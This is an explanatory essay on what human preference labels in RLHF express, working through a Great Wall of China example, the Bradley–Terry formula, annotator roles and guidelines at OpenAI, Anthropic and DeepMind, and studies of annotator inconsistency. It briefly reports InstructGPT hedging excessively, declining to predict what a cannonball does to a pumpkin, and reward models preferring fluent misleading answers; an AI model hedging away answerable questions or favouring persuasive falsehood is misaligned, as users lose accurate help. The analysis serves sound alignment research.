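# What human preference labels express: endorsement, approval or truth-tracking

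## From a human comparison to a reward score

A preference label records a judgement that one of two responses to the same prompt is better. Companies that build language models hire annotators to make these judgements and then train the models on them, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) calls RLHF the dominant way of fitting a model's outputs to human goals and values, and observes that the literature rarely states what role the annotators' judgements play.

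The omission matters because a label records only two responses and which one the annotator chose. The annotator may have accepted what the chosen response states, merely liked it, or judged it to be the true one of the two, and the label is the same in all three cases.

### The training pipeline

Training starts from a pretrained model, which has learned to predict the next words in a very large body of human writing. Its output reproduces the patterns of that writing, including misconceptions. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that a developer may want a model to be aware of a misconception that half of all people believe, but does not want the model to repeat it in half of its answers. Developers therefore need a way to select among the things the model could say, and RLHF uses a set of human comparisons to do this.

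*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT from its earlier model GPT-3. About 40 contractors first wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt. The researchers split each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of nine gave 36 comparisons, and used these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number.

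That number then served as the reward in a further round of training. The language model being trained, called the policy, wrote a response to a prompt, the reward model scored it, and the learning algorithm shifted the policy towards responses with higher scores. A penalty kept the policy close to the model that had learned from the demonstrations, and grew as the two models' word probabilities diverged. This round used some 31,000 prompts and no human labels, so whatever the annotators had in mind when they compared responses could affect the policy only through the reward model's score.

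*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still presents RLHF as the same system of preferences, reward model and constrained policy. Developers now combine it with other kinds of training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places it between instruction tuning, which teaches a model the format of an answer, and reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable answers. Lambert associates preference training largely with style, which fits many of the prompts in InstructGPT's comparison data. Of the customers' prompts, 45.6% asked for free generation, such as a short story, and 11.2% for brainstorming. But 12.4% were open questions, where a well-written response can still be false, and the annotators' rankings took the same form for these as for the other prompts.

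The method was applied to simulated robots and Atari games before it was applied to language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, and asked which clip was better. A clip of a robot attempting a backflip makes no claim for anyone to believe. A language model's response usually does, so preferring it may or may not mean believing what it says. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) see the move from control problems to language as the primary risk of learning preferences for language models, but their reason is that values are vaguer and more complex in language.

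### The Great Wall from the Moon

Suppose a user asks whether the Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon. Response A says yes in confident, pleasant prose, and Response B says no in plain prose.

B is right. NASA's *China's Wall Less Great in View from Space* (2005) states that the wall "certainly isn't visible from the Moon", and quotes the Apollo 12 astronaut Alan Bean, who reported that no man-made object is visible at that scale. But the belief that it is visible from there is old and widespread. An article in Scientific American cites a 1932 *Ripley's Believe It or Not!* cartoon that made the claim, and says people kept asking Neil Armstrong about it after he returned. Some annotators may well believe it too.

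Suppose also that 100 annotators compare the two responses, and that 70 prefer A and 30 prefer B. These figures are invented but plausible. The annotators who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which would correspond to a split of about 84 to 16 if every pair of responses had divided them in the same proportion. The split on the Great Wall pair is closer, as one would expect with a popular myth.

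### The Bradley–Terry formula

To get from choices to scores, a reward model needs a rule that connects the two. The prevalent rule, as Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report, is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses to the same prompt, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give A an even chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives it a probability of 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives an estimated chance that one will beat the other.

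The developer then looks for the scores that fit the recorded choices best. For each comparison, with w as the response that the annotator chose and l as the one she passed over, the loss is

loss = −ln σ(r(w) − r(l))

The loss is small when the reward model scores w well above l, and large when it scores l above w. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average loss over all comparisons. This amounts to maximum likelihood estimation, because it looks for the scores that make the annotators' choices most probable.

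Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. It expresses a response's score as a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model. A further term depends only on the prompt and cancels when two responses are compared. Replacing r with this expression in the same loss trains the policy directly on the labels, without reinforcement learning. The labels enter the calculation as before, so the method does not clarify what they mean.

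For the Great Wall pair the fit is easy to do by hand. Write d for the difference r(A) − r(B). Each of the 70 labels for A contributes −ln σ(d) to the loss and each of the 30 labels for B contributes −ln σ(−d), which gives a total of

L(d) = −70 ln σ(d) − 30 ln σ(−d)

The slope of this function is 100σ(d) − 70. It reaches zero where σ(d) = 0.7, and solving for d yields

d = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85

So the false answer scores 0.85 higher than the true one. This is the value for a reward model fitted to this pair alone. A real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so labels on other pairs will shift the figure somewhat.

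Only the difference between scores has meaning. Scores of 0.85 and 0 produce the same loss as scores of 100.85 and 100, so Ouyang and colleagues had to choose a zero point by convention, shifting the scale until the annotators' own demonstrations averaged zero. No score marks a response as true, or even as acceptable. A high score means that annotators would probably choose the response over a lower-scoring response to the same prompt. Lambert and colleagues therefore treat reward models as a target for optimisation, not as an accurate representation of human values.

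### One score, three explanations

Now take three different groups of 100 annotators, each of which splits 70 to 30 in favour of A.

In the first group, the 70 already believe that the wall is visible from the Moon, and they choose A because they agree with it. In the second, most of the 70 have no opinion about the wall and a few suspect that A is wrong, but they all choose A because they would rather receive a warm, fluent answer than a curt one. In the third, the 70 think their job is to report the facts. They weigh the two answers as carefully as they can and choose the wrong one.

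The loss L(d) depends only on how many people chose each answer, 70 for A and 30 for B, and not on their reasons, so its minimum is at 0.85 for every group. The minimum is the same for a mixed group in which 40 believers, 20 people who enjoyed the prose and 10 unlucky fact-checkers chose A. With 7,000 choices for A and 3,000 for B, the developer could be more certain of the 0.85 but would know no more about the reasons behind it.

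The statistical treatment of error does not set the third group apart, although only its members failed at what they were trying to do. Christiano and colleagues treat the reward as a "latent factor" behind people's judgements, and in fitting it they assume a 10% chance that a person answers at random. Under that assumption, the same 70 labels give a difference of about 0.96 instead of 0.85 for all three groups. An error in this model is a choice that departs from the annotators' own scale of better and worse, whatever the facts may be, so the 30 who chose the true answer look like noise.

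Testing the reward model on fresh labels doesn't help either. Ouyang and colleagues split their annotators into five groups and trained reward models with one group left out. The models predicted the choices of the annotators they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the left-out group with 69.6%. Both figures are good, but they measure only how well the models predict choices. By the same measure, a reward model that scores A above B is correct on 70 of the 100 Great Wall labels.

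Some of the 70 may have had no real view and simply clicked, but the count still includes their responses. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often respond without holding a genuine preference.

### Endorsement, approval and truth-tracking

Setting empty clicks aside, the three groups correspond to three readings of a preference label:

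- **Endorsement:** the annotator accepts what the response states as her own view, and so becomes answerable for it.
- **Approval:** the annotator has a favourable attitude to the response, which need not include accepting what it states.
- **Truth-tracking:** the label is evidence that the response is true, because annotators' choices vary with the facts, so that they favour true statements and would not have favoured them had they been false.

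The third reading concerns whether the labels track the truth, which good intentions do not guarantee. The fact-checkers in the example meant to track the truth but failed on this pair. Their labels might still track it on most other questions and fail to only where a myth is popular.

The choice of reading makes no difference to training on the Great Wall pair, because the score is 0.85 in each case and pushes the policy towards A by the same amount. But the groups would choose differently on other pairs. If B had been as warm and fluent as A, the second group, who chose on tone, would have had no reason to prefer A, while the believers would still have chosen it. If everyone read Alan Bean's report, the fact-checkers would probably change their answer and many of the believers might too, but the people choosing on tone would have no reason to.

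What a reward model rewards, and so what the policy learns to say, will therefore depend on which of these groups supplied the thousands of labels it was fitted to. If the labels express approval, the policy should learn an agreeable manner, and should give true answers as long as they are no harder to make agreeable than false ones. If the labels express endorsement, the policy will tend to repeat what the annotators believe, including the myths they share, in whatever tone. If the labels track the truth, the policy should become more accurate on subjects the annotators can judge, but the labels offer little protection against errors on subjects they can't.

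A developer who misreads the labels will try to fix the wrong problem, for instance by hiring better-informed annotators when the true answers were badly written. The mistake can also grow, since further training may move the policy well past the 70/30 split it started from. Clear instructions would narrow what the labels could mean if annotators had them and followed them, but the number 0.85 doesn't show what the annotators were asked to do.

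## What annotators are told to judge, and on whose behalf

Anyone interpreting a set of preference labels should begin with the instructions the annotators received and the rules the developer used to choose the annotators. One developer may ask "Which answer is true?" and another "Which answer would our company want to give?" Both may end up with 70 labels for the false answer about the Great Wall, but the labels are answers to different questions, and the two developers have different reasons for acting on them.

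### Extension, evidence and authority

Coyne distinguishes three models of the annotator's role. Under *extension*, annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. They should answer as the designers would, and the designers may overrule them whenever they don't. Under *evidence*, annotators inform the designers about a matter of fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, or about a community's opinion, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. Designers who disagree with the annotators have a reason to think again. Under *authority*, annotators have standing to decide how the system should behave, and the designers have a reason to act on the decision even if they still think it mistaken.

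Authority is the hardest of these to attribute to annotators paid by the task. Coyne accepts that a lone annotator has none, but he thinks a group can acquire it if the group is a random or representative sample of the population and the designers consent, much as a government can set up an independent agency and then leave it alone. He argues that the designers can hire the annotators, write the question and decide how to count the answers, and still not interfere once the process is running. If so, the group can have authority, but whether it does depends on what the designers do when they dislike a result.

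The role affects how a developer should collect labels. Coyne's recommendations come to this:

| Role | Whom to hire | What to ask, for example | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | "Which best fits company policy?" | Against the designers' own answers, or by agreement between annotators | Majority verdict |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | By agreement between annotators | Majority verdict |
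| Evidence about community opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | By neither method, since people may really differ | Keep the proportions |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | By neither method | By a fair rule, with majority vote as a starting point |

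Suppose the designers themselves believe the Great Wall myth and mark A as the correct answer in a screening test. Under extension, the 30 annotators who choose B count as mistaken, and the designers may drop them if they keep making such mistakes. That would remove the only annotators who were right and make a divided public look unanimous, so the remaining labels would mislead the designers whether they wanted evidence about the facts or about public opinion.

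Agreement between annotators is a weaker check on factual labels than the table suggests. Coyne recommends this check because agreement suggests that people are converging on a real standard, but they may also converge on a shared error. Two annotators picked at random from the 100 would agree on the Great Wall pair about 58% of the time. If 95 of the 100 believed the myth, agreement would rise to about 90%, but the labels would be worse evidence about the wall.

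How developers combine labels can also change the reward model's scores. With all 100 labels, the fit puts A ahead by 0.85. If the developer records only that the majority chose A, the loss for this pair becomes −ln σ(d), which keeps falling as d grows, so no finite d minimizes it. Other pairs and the details of training then determine how far ahead A ends up. Recording only the majority choice makes sense if disagreement is noise around one right answer, but it discards the information a developer needs to learn how opinion divides. InstructGPT's developers usually had only one annotator label each comparison, to save money, so they mostly had no labels to combine for a single pair.

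### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues write that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". This is one item in a list of influences that also includes the annotators, who produced the data, and OpenAI's customers, whose prompts supplied the topics. The researchers add that they do not claim any of these groups is the right source of preferences. Coyne takes the remark as a clear statement of extension, which is a view about whose preferences the labels ought to follow, but the researchers are describing whose preferences shaped the labels.

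The researchers' selection procedure supports Coyne's classification better than the quotation does. They compared candidates' answers with their own on two tasks, flagging sensitive content and ranking responses, and applied a soft cutoff at 75% agreement. Later they used a shared chat room to answer annotators' questions about difficult cases. But a second group of annotators, hired without the test, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for those who had passed it. These figures provide no evidence that the test produced a more uniform group, though they don't measure agreement with the researchers, which the test may have improved.

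Ouyang and colleagues also asked annotators to infer what the user who wrote the prompt wanted. For the training data, they told annotators to prioritize helpfulness to that user over truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". They explain that doing the same in training would have required difficult decisions about when the language model should refuse a request.

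Under the guidelines for the final evaluation, annotators could prefer a response for its helpfulness only if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medical advice. B clearly wins the Great Wall comparison under this rule, because A gets wrong the one fact the user asked for. Under the training priorities, an annotator who knew B was right could more easily justify choosing A if she thought the friendlier answer served the user better. Many annotators would object that a false answer to a factual question helps nobody. But one who disagreed could have chosen A for training and B for evaluation while believing the same thing about the wall, so a training label for A is weaker evidence that she believed the myth than an evaluation label for A would be.

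The instructions probably affected the finished system as well. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to reward epistemic humility, and they suspect this is partly why InstructGPT hedges too much. When they asked it what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, its answer was that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately.

Even an instruction to prefer truthful responses may leave annotators to decide what counts as true. In *Truth machines*, Munn, Magee and Arora (2023) write that annotators "have their own ideas of what constitutes truth", and they find traces of four theories of truth in InstructGPT. Pretraining favours claims that many people repeat, which resembles a consensus theory. The pursuit of helpfulness resembles a pragmatic theory, on which a true claim is one that works in practice. Annotators compare responses with the world as they know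 it, as in a correspondence theory. They also check whether responses fit their other beliefs, as in a coherence theory. For example, someone who knows little about antelopes can still reason that they are animals and so must eat.

Munn and colleagues base this on OpenAI's technical publications, online commentary and their own experiments with the models, and they report no interviews with InstructGPT's annotators. OpenAI's evaluation guidelines did define a truthful response as one that contains accurate information and doesn't mislead the user. Two annotators could accept that definition and still disagree about the wall, because one has read Alan Bean's report and the other is going by what everyone says. The second annotator is using common opinion as a guide to the facts. She would presumably change her answer if she read the report, so she need not think that common opinion makes a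 claim true. Her choice suggests that annotators given the same instruction to judge truth may check it in very different ways, some of them unreliable.

### Anthropic's assistant and Sparrow

Anthropic gave its annotators much more freedom. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to choose the more helpful and honest of two responses, but mostly let them interpret helpfulness and harmlessness "as they see fit". The researchers selected workers by spot-checking their writing, because they expected good writers to be good judges as well. They did not screen for agreement, and later found that they and the workers agreed only about 63% of the time.

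Coyne classifies this as evidence, because the researchers hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for lighter filtering. At one stage roughly 20 prolific workers accounted for about 80% of the data, and the researchers chose whom to keep by the sophistication and variety of their dialogues. The group was therefore not a representative sample, which weakens the case for classifying this as authority on the grounds that workers interpreted the criteria for themselves.

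Bai and colleagues told workers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. On a question like the one about the Great Wall, such a label mainly shows which answer seemed more helpful and honest on a first reading. The reward model that the researchers trained on these labels reached 86% accuracy on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. In its three most confident mistakes, though, it scored a thorough, sophisticated-sounding but misleading response higher than an admission of ignorance.

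In Anthropic's interface, the conversation continued from the response the worker chose, so her click both recorded a judgement and selected what she would reply to next. In a second task, workers tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the *more harmful* response. The first batch of data had 42,000 of these comparisons and 44,000 for helpfulness, so anyone who pooled the raw clicks without reading the instructions would interpret nearly half of them backwards.

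DeepMind asked annotators narrower questions. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a conversational question-answering system, and the 23 rules DeepMind wrote for it. In one task, annotators each received a single rule, such as "Do not offer financial advice", tried to make Sparrow break it, and then recorded whether it had. In a separate task, they chose the best of several possible replies. When Sparrow had searched the web, they saw its reply alongside the passage it had found. The researchers trained separate reward models on the two kinds of judgement.

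Coyne counts the rule judgements as evidence about an objective matter. This seems partly right, since whether a reply contains a threat doesn't depend on whether the annotator minds threats. But DeepMind's researchers chose the rules, so an annotator who applies them is also applying the researchers' decisions. Her label is little evidence of the reply's other properties. Financial advice breaks the rule even if it is sound and she agrees with it and is glad to have it. Glaese and colleagues report that annotators sometimes disagreed even on the narrower question of whether Sparrow had broken a rule, and that they often lacked the knowledge or context to tell whether the evidence supported a statement.

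None of these developers gave annotators authority. Coyne's main example of such authority is jury learning, a 2022 method that models each annotator separately and lets a developer choose which groups determine the outcome, and in what proportions.

### Guidelines since 2025

Current practice is harder to examine in this way. Lambert describes the collection of preference data as one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. Developers write highly detailed instructions and often pass them to annotators through data companies. As of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data. Developers do publish some datasets; *HelpSteer3-Preference*, by Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025), presents more than 40,000 human-annotated samples under a licence that permits reuse. Outsiders can count the choices in such a dataset, but they need the annotators' guidelines to interpret those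 choices.

Newer guidelines can be as ambiguous as the old ones. Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, an undated sample from a data vendor, tells annotators that the developer wants to learn "which type of responses people prefer to see from the model". This sounds like a request for evidence about public opinion, but the next lines say that meeting people's expectations means providing helpful, accurate and safe responses. An annotator who knows that the Great Wall myth is popular could use the text to defend choosing either A, as the answer people expect, or B, as the accurate one. One sample can't show how common such wording is.

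### Self-defeat, fragmentation and misattribution

Coyne describes three ways in which developers confuse the roles. One is *self-defeat*, in which parts of a pipeline work against each other, as in the selection of InstructGPT's annotators. The researchers screened candidates for agreement with their own judgements. They also asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they could identify sensitive speech for, because they wanted a team that could recognise it across many groups. A candidate who notices an insult that the researchers missed is the kind of person such a team needs, but noticing it lowers her agreement score.

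One could defend the procedure on the grounds that the researchers' own preference was to respect what each group finds offensive. Coyne accepts combining extension and evidence when the designers want annotators to follow some standard outside themselves. But he holds that the designers should then choose people who are good at following that standard, and agreement with the researchers is a poor test of this. He calls the remaining conflict minor.

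*Fragmentation* occurs when the instructions don't specify the annotators' role. Some annotators then apply company policy, others apply their own standards or what they take to be public opinion, and the reward model learns from the mixture. Coyne's example is an instruction to InstructGPT's annotators to ensure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless". The example is weaker than it looks because the sentence comes from the guidelines for the final evaluation, not the guidelines for labeling training data, and the same guidelines define the three terms and explain how to trade them off. In borderline cases, annotators were to ask themselves which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

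All 19 annotators who replied to a voluntary survey agreed that the instructions had made their task clear. This counts against fragmentation, but not decisively, because annotators can find a task clear and still differ over whose standard of harm they are applying. Coyne allows for this when he says that annotators may be unable to articulate the dilemma. He also suggests that fragmentation may partly explain why annotators often disagree. Hard questions and careless answers would also cause disagreement, and separating these causes from fragmentation would take experiments with different instructions, which Coyne calls for.

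*Misattribution* occurs when a developer's public account of its labels is inconsistent or doesn't match how it collected them. Coyne names no particular offender, so this example is invented. A company announces that a representative panel of citizens decided how its language model discusses elections, but it had first removed the panel members who disagreed with its own staff. The company claims to have deferred to the panel's authority, but it used the panel to extend its own judgement. If the model later causes harm, the panel will seem to share responsibility that belongs to the company. Ouyang and colleagues avoid this by stating that they aligned InstructGPT to the preferences of a specific group, not to human values in general.

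### Why a label counts and what it expresses

The three roles do not correspond to endorsement, approval and truth-tracking. Coyne's roles concern why a label should count with the designers. The three readings concern what the label expresses or indicates in the first place. Any role can occur with any reading:

| | Endorsement | Approval | Truth-tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Extension** | The annotator accepts the claim, and the designers hired her because she shares their views. | She likes the response, and the designers hired her because she shares their taste. | Her choices follow the facts, and the designers adopt them because they want accuracy. |
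| **Evidence** | Great Wall: 70 annotators believe A, and the designers learn how common the myth is. | Annotators like a response, and the designers learn what users will probably enjoy. | Annotators' choices follow the facts, and the designers gain a reason to believe the response. |
| **Authority** | A representative panel accepts a claim, and this settles what the system will say. | Great Wall: 70 members of a representative panel like A's warmth, and this settles how the system will sound. | A panel's decision counts both because it represents the public and because it is usually right, like a jury's. |

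In the cell for evidence and endorsement, the designers can infer from the labels that roughly 70% of the population believes the myth, if the annotators are a fair sample. The labels are not reliable evidence about the view from the Moon. In the cell for authority and approval, the designers have a reason to adopt a warm tone but no reason to think that A is true. In both cases, training still rewards A's false statement.

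Coyne advises designers to collect separate labels for separate qualities and to choose the role according to the standard at issue. Whether the wall is visible doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, so it calls for evidence about facts. How warm an answer should be is a matter of style, and there he gives more weight to the designers' own preferences. But a developer can choose the right role and still have the wrong labels for it. If the annotators preferred A for its tone, their labels are not evidence about the wall, even if the developer sincerely treats them as such.

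An annotator who answers as the designers would may neither believe nor like the response she chooses. Her label expresses a prediction about which response the designers would choose, and any endorsement or approval is the designers'.

The instructions and selection rules therefore help more in identifying the row than the column. To identify the column, we need to look at how annotators behave, including whether they would give the same answer twice.

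## Testing whether an annotator has a stable judgement at all

An annotator can choose between two responses without having a view about either. Her label then expresses no attitude toward the response she chose, whether endorsement or approval. Ghafouri and colleagues propose ways to detect such labels and try them on two published datasets. Both datasets contain scores on a 100-point scale rather than choices between two responses, so the results apply to preference labels only indirectly. For example, an annotator might score response A at 90 and response B at 60 on Monday, then A at 70 and B at 40 on Thursday. Both scores have fallen by 20 points, but she would give the same preference label.

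### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

The idea comes from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were often only weakly correlated. This suggested that many of them had no opinion and answered anyway. Survey researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. In 1995 the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often construct a preference as they answer, from whatever considerations seem relevant. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate.

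Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' responses into four categories and recommend a treatment for each:

- A *non-attitude* comes from an annotator who has no preference and answers because the task demands it. Developers should exclude it or give it less weight.
- A *constructed preference* is one she forms on the spot, so it may change with the context. It carries some information, but developers should improve the way they ask.
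- A *measurement artefact* results from a fault in the process, such as a misread scale or an unread response. Developers should fix the task or screen the annotators.
- A *genuine preference* reflects her real values or tastes, even if they are not fully settled. Developers can train on it.

Four tests of whether an annotator answers substantively similar questions consistently help separate the categories. Temporal consistency is the share of repeated items on which she gives the same answer. For a choice between two responses, coin-flipping would produce a value near 0.5. Framing consistency is the same share for reworded items, and order consistency is the same share for items shown in a different order. Cross-item consistency compares her answers to different items that concern the same value. Low temporal consistency suggests non-attitudes, low framing consistency suggests constructed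 preferences, and low order consistency suggests that she is saving effort.

Annotators can pass these tests and still judge different things. One may always take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may always take it to mean supportive. Annotators can also be consistently wrong, as when a person who firmly believes that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon chooses the false answer every time.

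### Identical exchanges in PRISM

The first dataset comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), in which 1,500 people held live conversations with 21 language models. Participants rated each response on a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but did not show it to them.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for near-identical exchanges that the same person had rated more than once, and counted a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent. They found 136 inconsistent pairs among 683, or 19.9%. They then kept only the 44 in which the prompt, the response and the model were all identical, and classified these by hand, considering among other things whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content:

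| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | A response that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A model's agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

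The researchers acknowledge that the classification depends on whether they could think of a reason for the change. Participants rated up to four opening responses side by side, so a plain greeting may have looked poor next to a warmer one and fine next to a malfunction. The researchers also classified seven of the eight cases with factual content as non-attitudes, including a correct explanation of the rules on burying a geocache (a container hidden for a treasure hunt), which scored 89 and 15. But people can learn facts between two ratings, or doubt an answer the researchers know to be correct. Because the researchers selected the 44 cases for their inconsistency, the table doesn't show how often people contradict themselves on identical items.

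Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores on 56.4% of their similar pairs. This is hard to reconcile with the 19.9%, but close to the 55% they obtain in a robustness check on 43,933 pairs. PRISM has 8,011 conversations, and pairing the four responses to each opening prompt would give six pairs per conversation, or about 48,000 in all. If the check includes these pairs, many of the supposed conflicts are cases in which someone liked one response to a prompt more than another response to the same prompt.

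### Reworded requests in PluriHarms

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each annotator's ratings within seven pairs of similar prompts, which gave 673 observations. They judged three of the pairs to be the same request in different words. For these pairs, an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of observations. In the most extreme case, one annotator gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, one mentioning "boron control systems" and the other "boron levels".

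In the other four pairs, the researchers considered one prompt clearly more harmful, but annotators scored it more than 15 points lower than the other in 7.9% of observations. The researchers interpret these reversals as non-attitudes and the large differences on equivalent prompts as constructed preferences.

How much this shows depends on whether the paired prompts are equivalent, which a single researcher decided. In one of the three pairs, one prompt asks how a security researcher would find weaknesses in an app "without exploiting them", while the other asks for detailed steps without that assurance. In the same analysis, a stated protective purpose counts as a real difference in harm for a pair about self-injury. Li and colleagues had a language model write each request at eleven levels of harm and kept at most two versions from each set, so some similar pairs may differ in harm by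 design. The analysis also includes no identical repeats, so it has no baseline for how much the scores would have moved without a change in wording.

### Removing the inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm classification of 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts and shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points, but their appendix supports smaller effects.

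They measured each annotator's inconsistency by dividing the spread of her scores within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, by their spread across random sets of prompts of the same size. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would therefore raise the overall mean by about half that gap, or 6.6 points.

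For the classifications, they repeatedly drew five annotators and took the majority verdict on whether a prompt scored above 50. Compared with draws from everyone, the verdict flipped on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when they drew only from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The published figure seems to come from adding the two counts, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%. The verdicts were also unusually easy to flip, because Li and colleagues took 64% of the prompts from the three middle levels of harm.

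A more serious problem is that the measure detects only consistency within themes. An annotator who gives 100 to every request about children and 20 to every request about money will look very consistent. Another who grades requests by severity, whatever their topic, will vary about as much within a theme as across random prompts, so her judgements will count as weakly structured or absent. The finding that inconsistent annotators are more lenient may therefore partly reflect different ways of judging harm.

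Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in inconsistency, so developers could not easily have screened these annotators out in advance. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting the labels would produce a better reward model.

### Is a choice made 75% of the time a preference?

A defender of current practice can accept that annotators are inconsistent but deny that this matters. Random utility models such as Bradley–Terry treat a choice as the result of a stable preference plus random noise. On this view, an annotator who chooses A over B 75% of the time has a weak but real preference for A, and how often she chooses B shows how weak it is. The Bradley–Terry formula converts these rates into a score difference of ln(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.10.

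Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to treat a constructed preference, where the annotator gives legitimate considerations different weights on different occasions. But they argue that the model can't distinguish such a preference from a non-attitude, where the annotator has no leaning to measure, or from variation caused by features the model should not learn, such as wording or position. Suppose an annotator always picks the response on the left, and the software has put A there in 75% of comparisons. Or suppose that 50 of 100 annotators firmly prefer A and the other 50 click at random, so about 75 choose A. The fitted difference is 1.10 in both cases, even though no annotator has a 75% preference for A.

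More elaborate statistics don't solve this problem. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) describes a method that estimates each annotator's reliability and infers "latent ground truth labels" from inconsistent ones. This makes sense where a true label exists, but the method will also infer a label where annotators have no preference.

The reply does show that an audit shouldn't demand perfect repetition. An annotator who consistently has a 75% chance of preferring one response over another will make the same choice twice only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). In a small retest described in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of responses again after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of them. Ignoring ties, a steady 80% leaning would produce that figure. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called the preferred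 response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers tested their reward model only on the "much better" labels, which is cautious but may discard weak preferences that were real.

### Beliefs about the trained agent

A stable judgement may depend on more than the response on the screen. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) argue that annotators also consider what the agent in training will be able to do. For example, a car reaches its destination sooner by driving along a cliff edge, but an annotator may prefer the longer inland route if she doubts that the car can drive the cliff route safely again.

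Their model keeps the Bradley–Terry form but replaces the score of a clip:

P(clip 1 preferred) = σ(α[V(clip 1) − V(clip 2)])

Here V is the sum of how much better each action in the clip is than what the agent would do on average in that situation, given the annotator's beliefs about the agent, with later actions discounted. The constant α determines how closely the annotator's choices follow V. Suppose a safe action earns 0, and a risky one leads to a point where the agent either wins 10 or loses 10. Two annotators who want the same thing and have seen the same clips can still disagree about which action is better. One expects the agent to win 70% of the time, so she values the risky action at +4 and prefers it. The other expects it to win 40% of the time, so she values the risky action at −2 and prefers the safe one.

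Dandekar and colleagues first tested the consequences with simulated annotators, in a seven-by-seven grid with a goal and two cliffs. The agent acted at random a fixed share of the time, and they varied the share that the annotator assumed. When the agent made no random moves, labels from an annotator who assumed this led to an average return of 7.92, compared with 3.47 from one who assumed 50%. When half its moves were random, the correct assumption gave −7.36 and assuming none were random gave −8.45. At 10% randomness, however, wrongly assuming no random moves worked best.

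They then recruited 259 people to compare clips of simulated driving. One group first watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video. Each person then judged 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair showed legal driving, but one was faster and the other more cautious. After attention checks and balancing, 46 people remained in each group, and the analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence. Those who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. In a random pairing of one person from each of these two groups, the person who had seen the crash was 31 percentage points more likely to have the stronger preference for caution than the weaker one. The group without a video did not differ significantly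 from either.

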